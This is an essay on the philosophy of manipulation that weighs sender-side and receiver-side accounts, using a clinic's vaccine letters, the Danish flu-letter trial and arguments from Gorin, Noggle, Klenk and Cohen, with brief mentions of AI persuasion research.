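# Where manipulation lies: how a message is chosen, or how it works on the receiver

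## Two questions about a persuasive message

Manipulation is a kind of influence over what someone believes, feels or does. Everyday examples include guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt their own judgment. Calling someone manipulative is usually a criticism. According to Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the first philosophical papers on the meaning of the word appeared only in the 1970s, and few followed until the 2000s, when Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people toward one option) prompted more. AI systems that write persuasive text have since made the question of what counts as manipulation urgent for regulators and developers too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, treats the line between harmful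 manipulation and legitimate influence as hard to draw.

Two broad views try to distinguish manipulation from other persuasion by looking at process. The sender is whoever or whatever issues a message, and the receiver is the person it is sent to. On the sender-side view, a message is manipulative because of how or why the sender chose it. On the receiver-side view, it is manipulative because of how it changes the receiver's mind. The two views often agree, and it takes a slightly contrived example to show where they differ.

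Suppose a clinic wants more of its patients to get a vaccine. The staff write twelve letters in which every statement is accurate. One gives the rate of serious illness among people who skip the vaccine. Another says the vaccine also lowers the risk of a heart attack. A third says most patients at the clinic have already booked, and a fourth includes the senior doctor's personal recommendation. The staff send each letter to a few hundred patients, then mail the one that led to the most bookings to everyone else on the list. Has the clinic manipulated its patients?

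Researchers in Denmark did something close to this in autumn 2022, when they randomly assigned 964,870 people aged 65 and over, by household, to receive either usual care or one of nine electronic letters about the flu vaccine. MDedge's *NUDGE-FLU* gives the wordings. One letter presented vaccination as a gain ("Protect yourself and your loved ones"), another presented going without it as a loss, another asked readers to help beat last year's 78% uptake, another quoted a senior health official, and another informed readers that the vaccine also seems to protect against heart attacks and heart failure. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Risk of heart problems makes Danes get flu vaccination* (2023), only two strategies did significantly better than usual care. Uptake was 80.12% with no letter, 80.85% with a plain letter sent twice, and 81.00% with the heart letter. The heart letter's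 gain is under one percentage point, but an editorial that MDedge quotes put it at more than 8,500 extra people across the whole study population. Sanofi, which makes flu vaccines, paid for the trial.

The best letter in a real-world comparison gave its readers a reason, but this supports the clinic less than it seems to. The researchers counted vaccinations, and that count doesn't show whether readers weighed the heart benefit or were just frightened by the words "heart attacks". The success of the repeated letter is even harder to classify, since a second copy contains no new reason. It may just have reminded people who meant to book and forgot.

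### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define rational persuasion as trying to influence someone by offering reasons they can think about and evaluate. They describe coercion as constraining a person's options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. A clinic persuades patients when it explains a vaccine's benefits and side effects and invites them to decide, and it coerces them when it threatens to drop anyone who is unvaccinated. In both cases the patients can see what the clinic is doing.

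Persuasion changes what people do, just as coercion does. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion all meet this definition, so the fact that a letter raised bookings is not evidence of manipulation. For Noggle, rational persuasion differs from the others in how it changes a choice. It helps people make choices that fit the facts about how to get what they want, or revise what they want in light of their deeper values, so it preserves their autonomy and may strengthen it.

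Cohen shows that defining manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion takes in far too much. People smile at the clerk when they want good service, and they dress well for job interviews. Neither the smile nor the suit is an argument, but normally nobody would call either one manipulative. Cohen also considers deception, and finds that manipulation does not reduce to persuasion, coercion, deception or any known combination of them. The clinic's letters are accurate, so the example does not involve lying, but accuracy alone does not rule out manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle revised in March 2026, raises the worry that even purely informational nudges might manipulate through the choice of which information to present.

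The dispute does not cover situational manipulation, which Noggle distinguishes from psychological manipulation. Psychological manipulation works on the target's state of mind, while situational manipulation rearranges the circumstances so that the manipulator still gets the result they want. Politicians who redraw electoral districts in their own favor manipulate the situation, and they need not change any voter's mind. The clinic's letters can only work psychologically.

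### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides the theory of manipulation into two questions. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always immoral, and if not, when and why it is. The sender-side and receiver-side views are both answers to the identification question.

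People easily confuse the two questions. Someone who defends the clinic by pointing out that vaccines save lives gives a reason to think the letter was justified. That answers the evaluation question but leaves open whether the letter manipulated anyone. Conversely, a critic might object that the clinic experimented on its patients without telling them, and the objection could be sound even if no patient was manipulated.

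Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, which would close the gap by building the verdict into the word. The encyclopedia entry quotes Allen Wood's argument that moral debate goes better when words like "manipulation" pick out objective facts about a situation, which can then serve as grounds for condemning or approving it. A built-in verdict also fits some cases badly. For example, most people would think an interrogator justified in manipulating a captured terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb.

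The remaining positions on the evaluation question have different implications for the clinic. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, it always counts morally against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. The clinic might then be right to send a manipulative letter that saves lives, but it should prefer an honest letter that works equally well. If manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, some circumstances cancel the presumption against it altogether, and in those circumstances the clinic would have no moral reason to look for another letter. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption sometimes disappears and that weightier considerations can override it when it remains. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, partly because he counts so many small social kindnesses as manipulation.

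The answers constrain each other. A theorist who counts every influence other than persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and who holds that manipulation is absolutely wrong, has to condemn the smile at the clerk. Most would take that as a reason to revise the definition, the moral claim or both.

### Judging by process

Neither the sender-side nor the receiver-side view judges a message by whether its conclusion is true. Even if the vaccine is excellent, a clinic that filled its appointment book by shaming anxious patients would be open to a charge of manipulation. If the vaccine later turned out to be nearly useless, a clinic that had carefully laid out the best evidence of the time would have been mistaken but would not have manipulated anyone. Truth matters in a narrower way to some receiver-side accounts, which count a false belief planted by the sender as a fault in the receiver's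 thinking, even when it leads the receiver to a true conclusion.

Benefit to the receiver does not settle the matter either. According to the encyclopedia entry, showing that paternalistic nudges help the people they steer does not end the debate over them, and few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) similarly argues that AI systems that aim at healthier behavior or better learning can still use manipulative means. Anne Barnhill's definition is a partial exception. For her, a manipulator leaves people with beliefs, desires or feelings that fail to meet the proper standards, in ways that typically do not serve their interests. The target's interests are therefore part of the definition, though "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits its target.

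Some laws instead judge a message by its results. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast that approach with their own at Google DeepMind. They call the subversion of a person's reasoning a process harm, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and a damaging change in belief or behavior an outcome harm. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, they counted the manipulative cues in an AI model's messages and separately measured how far participants changed their views and actions. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Their measure of success is imprecise because it also includes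 changes of mind that honest argument produced. Even so, a regulator who looks for harmful results and a tester who looks for manipulative cues should expect to flag different conversations.

### Four cases

On the simplest sender-side view, what matters is why the sender chose the message. Michael Klenk's test, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, is whether the goal of revealing reasons to the receiver explains the sender's choice of means. The clinic's staff did not apply that goal when they picked the winning letter. They practiced selection for effect, meaning they chose the letter because it did better than the others at producing a response they wanted. On the simplest receiver-side view, what matters is whether the letter engages the patient's capacity to weigh reasons, or instead bypasses it or subverts it (engages it but makes it work badly). These two facts can vary independently, which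 gives four cases.

| | The letter works through reasons | The letter bypasses or subverts reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinic chose it for its effect on bookings** | Sender-side: manipulation. Receiver-side: no manipulation. | Both views: manipulation. |
| **The clinic chose it because it sets out the reasons well** | Both views: no manipulation. | Sender-side: no manipulation. Receiver-side: manipulation. |

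The clinic's procedure determines the row, which is how the letter was chosen. The column is how the letter works on its readers, and that depends on which letter won and why. The staff may never find out why it won.

The two views agree in two cases. A doctor who reads all twelve letters, runs no trial, and sends the one that explains the benefits and risks most clearly has done nothing wrong on either view, provided that patients respond to the explanation. A sender who picks a wording because it exploits a quirk of judgment does wrong on both. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) describes a doctor who wants a very ill patient to give up a treatment. The doctor could tell her that 90 percent of patients survive it, but instead says, just as truthfully, that 10 percent do not, knowing that this wording will put her off, and she declines. The same would be true of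 the clinic if its winning letter differed from a losing one only in describing the same risk more frighteningly.

The two views disagree about a careful doctor who chooses a letter for its clarity, but whose patients book because an accident of phrasing plays on their fears. The receiver-side view counts this as manipulation because the patients' reasoning went wrong, while the other view does not, because the doctor had good grounds for choosing the letter. Published definitions often avoid the receiver-side result by adding a condition about the sender. In Gorin's statement of the dominant view, the influencer must bypass or subvert the receiver's reason *intentionally*, and Akbulut and colleagues likewise write of "deliberately" circumventing it. Under that condition the doctor has not manipulated anyone, but the definition no longer depends only on what happens to the receiver. The section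 "Messages that bypass reason by accident, and accounts that join the two views" covers this case.

In the remaining case, the clinic's winning letter wins because it gives a good reason, as the Danish heart letter may have done. A defender of the clinic can say that it had to send some letter, and that any letter would have had some effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers this kind of argument with the example of a packed subway car. Passengers inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival arrives late for the interview. The reply is strong against the frightening phrasing but weaker here, because a shove is unwelcome whatever its motive, while a patient who learns something true and relevant about heart attacks has not obviously been harmed. Gorin nevertheless argues that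 one person can manipulate another by offering only good reasons and sound arguments. "Sound arguments chosen because they work" discusses that claim.

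## Manipulation as a fault in how the receiver is moved

A surgeon may operate only on a patient who has agreed, so it matters whether the agreement was the patient's own. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation is in a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King.

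The receiver-side view explains this directly. Consent carries weight because it expresses the patient's own judgment of the reasons for and against, and a signature no longer does that if an influence disables or distorts the judgment. The surgeon's motives matter much less. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation mainly for the fee, but explains the risks and alternatives fairly, and the patient thinks them over and agrees. The surgeon may deserve criticism, but the consent still seems valid.

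*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for objecting to manipulation, and both concern the receiver. The Kantian ground is that manipulation deprives people of agency and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist ground is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a choice that an outsider has in effect made for them will probably be worse. For example, a patient who panics at the clinic's heart letter may book without considering something the clinic might not know, such as a bad reaction to an earlier shot.

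The view could also make manipulation easier to detect. A hospital that suspects a leaflet of distorting decisions can give half its patients one wording and half another, with the same facts in both. If the two groups choose differently, the wording influenced some of them, regardless of who wrote it or why. This test is most useful where motives are hard to find. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation on social media nobody can identify one. Graff concludes that manipulation is the wrong concept for those cases. A receiver-side theorist can reply that manipulation doesn't require such an intention or attitude.

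Sarah Buss, whose objection the encyclopedia entry reports, doubts that the wrong of manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulators don't take away their targets' power of choice, because they usually depend on their targets to make a choice. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since courtship is full of it. Her first argument succeeds against anyone who thinks manipulation removes choice, but explaining why manipulation undermines consent requires only the weaker claim that it spoils the choice. Massimo Renzo treats the target's participation as part of the complaint, because manipulators use a person's capacity to respond to reasons to serve their own ends. A receiver-side theorist can also accept that some manipulation, as in courtship, is harmless, because the view answers only the identification question of what counts as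 manipulation.

### Going around reason

The simplest version of the view is that manipulators bypass reason completely. Gorin describes the rational capacities as the ability to revise beliefs by the basic rules of logic, weigh options against one's beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values as new information comes in, and act on the resulting judgment. A complete bypass would use none of these. The clearest examples are thought experiments. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man named Black who can control Jones's brain precisely enough to determine what Jones chooses. Alfred Mele imagined a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash Beth, an easygoing academic, into working tirelessly. Subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work the way people imagine, but if it did, it would be a real example.

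Requiring manipulation to bypass reason completely would exclude nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation. In Gorin's Election case, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches, though he is very skeptical that God exists. If the quotations win him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters, but only by relying on their reason, because they have to infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to support him. A guilt trip also relies on reason, since the target has to understand the accusation.

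A more promising version is that the receiver doesn't notice the influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Sunstein's *Manipulation* opens with a real example. In 2012, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words, to see whether this would change the emotions the users displayed. Users had no easy way to tell what was missing from their feeds.

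Defining manipulation as hidden influence explains well why it threatens autonomy. On many accounts autonomy requires critical reflection on what moves us, and people cannot reflect on an influence they haven't noticed. The definition also implies, plausibly, that the clinic's heart letter isn't manipulative. A patient who books because of the letter can say exactly why, so the influence is in the open, even though the patient knows nothing about the trial used to pick the letter. A sentence saying that most patients have already booked is a harder case, because readers can see it without noticing how strongly it influences them.

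But some manipulation is easy to notice. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is hiding nothing, and neither are friends who press someone to smoke. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield propose instead that manipulation requires a hidden intention, but the teenager plainly wants the phone. Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but nagging seems to work just as well when they can't. Their proposal also requires an observer to know the sender's mind after all, because whether an intention is hidden depends partly on what the sender intends. And as Cohen points out, no general norm requires people to disclose their intentions to everyone they deal with.

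### Interfering with reason

On Joseph Raz's account, manipulation need not involve hiding anything. He writes that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This distinguishes the two clearly but does not explain what counts as perverting the way someone decides. Gorin's paper is largely an attempt to answer that question. He calls the view he argues against the "bypass or subvert" view. After using Election to rule out complete bypassing, he tries three readings of "subvert".

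One reading is active interference. The manipulator produces a state of mind in which the receiver's rational capacities cannot work properly. In Gorin's Legislation case, officials want a law that will tighten their grip on power and enrich their patrons. They make frightening statements through a compliant press, then present the bill as a security measure, and it passes with little opposition. Frightened citizens give too much weight to safety and examine the rest of the bill badly. The interference can also come after a good decision. If I have grudgingly agreed to go to a play with you, and on the way I set off your suppressed compulsion to check the stove, you turn back against your own settled judgment. (Gorin takes this example from Eric Cave.)

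Active interference does not cover Gorin's Futile Treatment, the case of the doctor who chose the grimmer of two equivalent figures. Ms. Jackson is ninety and has at most six months to live. One of her ailments is curable, but the treatment is scarce and another patient would benefit more. She believes that no attempt to extend her life is futile, and she demands the treatment. Dr. Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it. He quotes the death rate to spare her feelings, and she refuses a treatment she would not have received anyway.

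Dr. Rasmussin has exploited a weakness Ms. Jackson already had, without frightening her into confusion or setting off a compulsion. The weakness is the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same information is worded differently. This may be the best single case for the receiver-side view. A 90 percent chance of survival is a 10 percent chance of death, so someone who accepts the treatment under one description and rejects it under the other cannot be responding only to the odds.

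However, a patient might reasonably take a doctor's choice of the grim figure as a hint that the doctor advises against the treatment, and here the hint would be accurate. Gorin rules this out by assuming that the framing effect was decisive. A hospital comparing two leaflets could not assume this. The comparison would show that the wording mattered, but the hospital would need to do further work to show that the patients' reasoning had gone wrong.

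To cover Futile Treatment, Gorin supposes that the function of the rational capacities is to help people achieve their own ends. Subverting those capacities then means moving someone by a process that keeps the capacities from serving that function. Ms. Jackson's overriding aim in medical matters is to extend her life, and the framing led her away from it. On this account, it doesn't matter that the doctor did not create her bias. Legislation fits too, as long as the citizens would have opposed the bill had they been calm.

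Gorin has two objections to this reading, each based on a case. In the first, a severely depressed patient finds it hard to reach the decision that fits her own considered judgment, and her doctor uses the framing effect to help her reach it. The framing serves her ends better than her impaired reasoning would have. Gorin thinks the doctor does nothing wrong, not even *pro tanto*, but still manipulates her. In the second, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, brings him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself, and his reasoning served the ends he had.

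On the remaining, more demanding reading, reason's function is to guide people toward what they really have reason to do, whether or not they recognize it. If Jacques was wrong to think that a godless life is worthless, James moved him away from his real reasons by exploiting that error. Gorin arrives at this reading from Claudia Mills's view that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. James never told Jacques that atheism was a reason to die, so Gorin amends her view to include exploiting a mistake the target has already made. He then rejects the amended view too, because a sender who cares only about what works will sometimes find that good reasons work best, a possibility discussed in "Sound arguments chosen because they work".

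Even without that last objection, moving from a person's own ends to real reasons makes the observer's judgment harder. An observer can learn Ms. Jackson's ends by asking her what she wants, but to judge by real reasons, the observer has to decide whether Jacques was right about the meaning of life. The encyclopedia entry raises the same difficulty for accounts on which manipulators interfere with people's ability to respond to reasons, since reasons may be moral or prudential, subjective or objective, and such an account is difficult to evaluate until a theorist says which ones matter.

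### Causing a mistake

In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) defends the Mistake Account, which holds that an influence is manipulative when it works by introducing a mistake into the receiver's thoughts, feelings or reasoning. In work going back to 1996, he has argued that mistakes include emotions that don't fit the situation and attention to something that matters less to the choice at hand, as well as false beliefs. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational feelings, all of which are mistakes.

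Such trickery is easier to explain than pressure such as nagging, which does not look like a trick. Theorists have long divided between treating manipulation as trickery and treating it as pressure that falls short of coercion. Rudinow and others accept both, so that an influence is manipulative if it involves either one. This covers the cases but gives no reason why a single word should apply to both. Noggle, in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, finds the common element in *akrasia*, or weakness of will: acting against one's own better judgment. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target gives in akratically. The nagged parent buys the phone while still thinking it is a bad idea. The parent's mistake is in acting, whereas Othello's mistakes are in believing and feeling.

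It is doubtful that this is true of all manipulative pressure. A parent nagged for a phone may sensibly decide that a week of peace is worth buying one. The nagging has made refusal more unpleasant, and the parent has responded correctly to that change. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who remains unconvinced about a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. That patient might also be acting prudently, since a good relationship with one's doctor is worth something. Noggle can say that these people were only pressured, not manipulated, but many would still call the doctor manipulative. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether the claim about akrasia is convincing.

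### Feelings, warnings and guilt

The Mistake Account handles emotion much better than the view that manipulation is any influence that does not work through reasons. On that view, a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is manipulative whenever it tells smokers nothing new, and so is asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Few people believe either claim. Cohen extends the objection to speech. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, and the listener learns which from tone and manner, neither of which is an argument. If every non-rational element of communication counted as bypassing reason, all language would be manipulation.

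One repair is to widen the idea of reason so that appeals to emotion can count as rational persuasion. By itself this does not solve the problem, because the theorist still has to say which appeals are manipulative. Noggle's test is whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's decision-making situation. For example, a smoker may know the statistics and feel nothing about them. A picture that brings the smoker's fear into line with the danger corrects a fault, while one that makes the fear much too strong creates a fault.

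Judged by its effects, the same picture can therefore inform one reader and mislead another. Suppose the clinic added a photograph of a flu patient on a ventilator. An 85-year-old with a weak heart who had never taken flu seriously might feel about the right amount of alarm, while a healthy 30-year-old might come away with an exaggerated idea of the risk. The clinic could not tell from its booking figures which readers it had informed and which it had misled. The test also needs a standard for how much fear is appropriate. For flu in old age, the rate of serious illness gives at least a rough one. Cohen observes that norms for emotions and desires are usually much murkier, and gives the example of persuading a partner to give a relationship another chance.

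Guilt trips are open, but they typically work by making the target feel undeserved or excessive guilt, so they fit the Mistake Account without any appeal to akrasia. By the same reasoning, Noggle thinks it isn't manipulative to try to make someone feel guilty for doing something clearly immoral. Cohen disagrees in part, arguing that a person can rub in a justified rebuke manipulatively even when the guilt it produces is entirely fitting. Noggle could reply that rubbing it in makes the guilt excessive. That will often be true, but Cohen's claim is about cases where the guilt remains fitting.

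Cohen's most awkward case for Noggle is a shrewd beggar who watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father. The father often gives to charity, but he would not have stopped in the street a minute earlier. Now, with his hand in his pocket and his children beside him, he finds the contrast between the chocolates and the beggar's need hard to ignore, and he gives. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulated him, although the father acted on his own values and made no mistake. A defender of the receiver-side view can deny that this is manipulation, since the beggar picked the moment when a real reason to give would be most vivid. Anyone who finds that denial hard to accept is probably reacting to the beggar's planning, which is a fact about the sender.

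### What counts as a mistake, and by whose standard

People also disagree about when a mistake has occurred. In Thaler and Sunstein's example, a cafeteria puts salad at eye level so that more customers will take it. Noggle counts this as trickery, because a dish's position on the shelf is no reason to eat it. Cohen replies that someone with a short lunch break is sensible to take the acceptable food in front of them, and calling that a mistake would imply that almost everyone in a hurry makes one.

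Sunstein's working definition, which Cohen quotes, allows for this. Under it, an attempt to influence people's choices is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. Because of the word "sufficiently", the suit at the interview, the friendly tone of voice and perhaps the salad need not count as manipulative. But somebody has to decide how much engagement is enough. Cohen argues that the answer comes from prevailing conventions about how people may influence one another, so people need a good grasp of what manipulation is before they can use the definition. A regulator might accept that, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that manipulation consists of some fault in the receiver's thinking that an investigator could find without knowing the local customs.

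The question of whose standard applies is harder to avoid. Suppose the clinic's doctor sincerely but wrongly believed that the vaccine prevents heart attacks, and patients booked because the letter convinced them that it does. If the standard for mistakes is objective, as Jason Hanna argues it should be, the doctor manipulated them. On Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to get people to fall short of ideals that the manipulators themselves accept, so the doctor did not manipulate anyone. Similarly, someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not lied. Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

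Noggle's formulations differ in a related way. In his article on pressure and trickery, he describes manipulation as the *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake, which requires someone with that aim. In his 2025 definition, it is influence that *operates* by introducing a mistake, which could in principle come from a sender without that aim. The well-meaning doctor fits only the later definition. To avoid counting the doctor as a manipulator, a theorist has to consider the sender's aim again, or at least the sender's beliefs about what is true. An inspector who had the letter and could interview every patient would then still need to find out what the doctor had believed.

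## Manipulation as choosing means without regard for reasons

An inspector who needs to find out what the doctor believed is already investigating the sender, and sender-side theorists think that is where manipulation lies. Klenk (2021) defends this position in *(Online) manipulation* against the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a customer a more expensive model by asking what their colleagues would think of it. If the customer sees what he is doing, the hidden-influence view implies that no manipulation took place, though he behaved just as he would have with a customer who did not notice. Klenk adds that if people can prevent manipulation by spotting it, those who fail to spot it seem partly at fault, and governments may end up educating the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

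A receiver-side theorist can reply that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed. Klenk's account covers only acting manipulatively, and he treats what happens to the target separately. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) proposes that behavior is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello could complain about how Iago led him to believe that Desdemona was unfaithful even if the belief were true. Sender-side accounts therefore address whether the clinic acted manipulatively in choosing its letter, not whether its patients decided well.

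### Leading people astray by one's own lights

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move another person's lever away from its ideal setting. In one example, B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. In another, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he wants, and he sulks to make her give his preference more weight than he thinks it deserves.

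This view belongs on the sender's side only because of whose ideals count. Noggle considers using objective ideals or the target's own, but settles on what the influencer takes to be ideal for the target. One reason is that lying works the same way, since people who assert what they believe to be false are lying even if it turns out to be true. The other is that influencers can then always tell whether they are manipulating someone. Noggle thinks it makes little sense to forbid manipulation to people who have no way of knowing when they are doing it.

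As with the pictures on cigarette packets, the same technique can be manipulative in one case and not in another. On this account, it depends on which way the speaker means to move the listener. People who describe starving children vividly because they think the listener cares too little are practising moral persuasion.

Sincere people are a problem for this view. It implies that a racist who believes that fear of another group is warranted does not manipulate the people he frightens, and neither does an advertiser who believes the advertisement. Gillian Brock offered Noggle the sincere advertiser as a counterexample, and he replied that an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat does not lie either. He thinks a sincere racist may even be worse than one who is pretending, but has a different vice. By the same reasoning, clinic staff who thought patients ought to be as alarmed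 as the most frightening letter made them would not be manipulating anyone.

Klenk objects in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that many manipulators have no plan for how their targets' minds should go wrong. In the salad example, the cafeteria manager just wants people to eat salad. If they take it for a poor reason, that is a side effect, and a manager who wanted them to choose badly would seem no more manipulative than one who didn't care. Klenk also describes a politician who makes sexist remarks because his opponents' anger will put off undecided voters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexism, so he has not tried to move his opponents' emotions away from the ideal. Klenk concludes that theorists should look at what manipulators fail to care about instead of what they intend.

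### Reasons as levers

Noggle credits Claudia Mills with much of his approach. In her 1995 article "Politics and Manipulation", Mills argues that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, she adds that manipulators know these reasons are bad. Noggle points out that this leaves out people like Hansel, who offer no reasons at all. But Mills also claims that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". They care whether a reason will move the listener, not whether it supports the conclusion.

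These two claims don't fit together, as Gorin observes. Someone who judges reasons only by their effect has no preference for bad ones as such. Bad reasons may work best on a careless audience and good ones on a careful audience, and the same sender could switch between them without a change of attitude. If Mills keeps the requirement that the reasons be bad, a manipulator who switches to good reasons for a well-informed audience stops manipulating merely because that audience is hard to fool. If she keeps the claim about attitude instead, someone can manipulate while offering only good reasons.

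Marcia Baron focuses on the manipulator's attitude. In 2003 she treated manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess in how much and by what means someone tries to steer other people. At the opposite extreme is the person who lets a drunk guest drive home to avoid interfering. In 2014 she described the manipulator's state of mind as wanting to get someone to do something and being reckless about how. This does not require a plan to mislead, so a person who sulks until they get their way may be manipulating others without thinking of it that way.

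According to the encyclopedia entry, "an excess of influence" may be too broad an account of manipulation, because coercion is an excess too. Pressing good arguments on someone who has the right to decide alone and has asked to be left alone is also excessive, but it seems overbearing rather than manipulative. Recklessness about means is a narrower idea, though it leaves open what the manipulator is reckless about. Klenk's answer is whether the means reveal reasons.

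### Indifference

In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) defines manipulation by the test already applied to the clinic. People who set out to influence someone manipulate that person unless they choose their means in order to reveal reasons. Revealing reasons means helping people act, think or feel as their reasons support, because they recognize those reasons. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion.

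The definition concerns why the sender chose these means, not the sender's goal. An organization might explain how its algorithm works because it sincerely believes in openness, and still have to decide between text and video. Choosing video because it will win the organization favor is manipulation, but choosing it because people learn better from it is not. Likewise, whether the clinic's letter is manipulative depends on why the staff mailed it rather than one of the other eleven.

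Klenk adopts what he calls the narrow reading, on which only the sender's motives count. A sender who tries to reveal reasons and fails has not manipulated anyone, but a sender with some other aim has, even if they happen to reveal reasons. He supports this by noting that a deceiver can accidentally bring someone to believe the truth. But many people would say that such a person only tried to deceive, which weakens the analogy. Lying is a better analogy, since a lie is still a lie when it happens to be true.

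Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Liars pay attention to the truth because they want their listeners to believe something else, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Noggle's 1996 manipulators resemble liars because they have an idea of what the target ought to believe or feel and try to lead the target away from it. Klenk's manipulators resemble bullshitters. What they say may well be true, and their reasons may be good, but that isn't why they chose them. The comparison also helps explain Iago, who seems an odd example of negligence because he plans so carefully. Klenk thinks Iago takes great care over whether his scheme will work but none over whether Othello sees the reasons that bear on the matter.

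Klenk sees another resemblance between bullshit and manipulation. Some philosophers hold that deception requires a setting in which people expect the truth. Klenk thinks bullshit and manipulation require no such setting, so lovers and bantering friends can manipulate each other even when nobody expects to be given reasons.

### Two conditions and three cases

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk turns this attitude into two conditions on what would have happened in other circumstances:

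1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the receiver, the sender would have chosen a different method.
2. If the sender had chosen the method, it would have revealed reasons to the receiver.

He names them Negligence I and Negligence II, which is confusing, because careful senders meet both. A sender manipulates by violating either one.

Klenk takes his example of a guilt trip from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. Mike thinks that much guilt is appropriate, so on Noggle's 1996 account he has not manipulated her. Klenk's first condition depends on whether Mike would have tried something else if the remark had not helped Janice see a reason to stay home. He keeps repeating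 it even though it tells her nothing new after the first time, which suggests that he wouldn't have. On Klenk's account, he manipulated her.

In Klenk's manuscript, a marketer puts up a poster describing the actual benefits of a new medicine. Klenk uses the case to show that his standard is not too demanding. The marketer may want only sales and need not care about the aims of everyone who walks past, provided the poster is meant to sell the medicine by showing people why they might want it. But plenty of real marketers would have put up anything that sold as well, and they fail the test. Two identical, accurate posters can therefore differ in whether they are manipulative.

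Taken literally, the first condition clears the clinic's staff of manipulation, although they seem like an easy case because they would have mailed whichever letter led to the most bookings. Suppose the heart letter did best because patients found a good reason in it. Had it revealed no reason, fewer of them would have booked, another letter would have done best, and the staff would have mailed that one. They therefore meet the condition despite not caring about reasons at all. The same thing happens in one of Klenk's central examples, in which Mark threatens to hurt himself unless his wife Carola eats the lunch he cooked. His threat works by giving her a reason to eat. If it had given her none, he would presumably have tried something else.

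To get the verdict Klenk wants, the condition has to hold the effect fixed. The question should be whether the staff would still have mailed the letter if it had produced just as many bookings *without* revealing reasons, and they would have. Klenk's 2021 article comes close to this when it describes a typical manipulator as thinking, roughly, that they would have used the method even if it hadn't revealed the target's reasons. But Klenk reverses the test when applying it to Headspace, a meditation app. Klenk asks whether the designers would have chosen its reminder messages if those had not revealed reasons for being mindful, and writes that the answer "no" would show manipulation. On Klenk's own definition, the answer "yes" would show it.

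### Mr Spock

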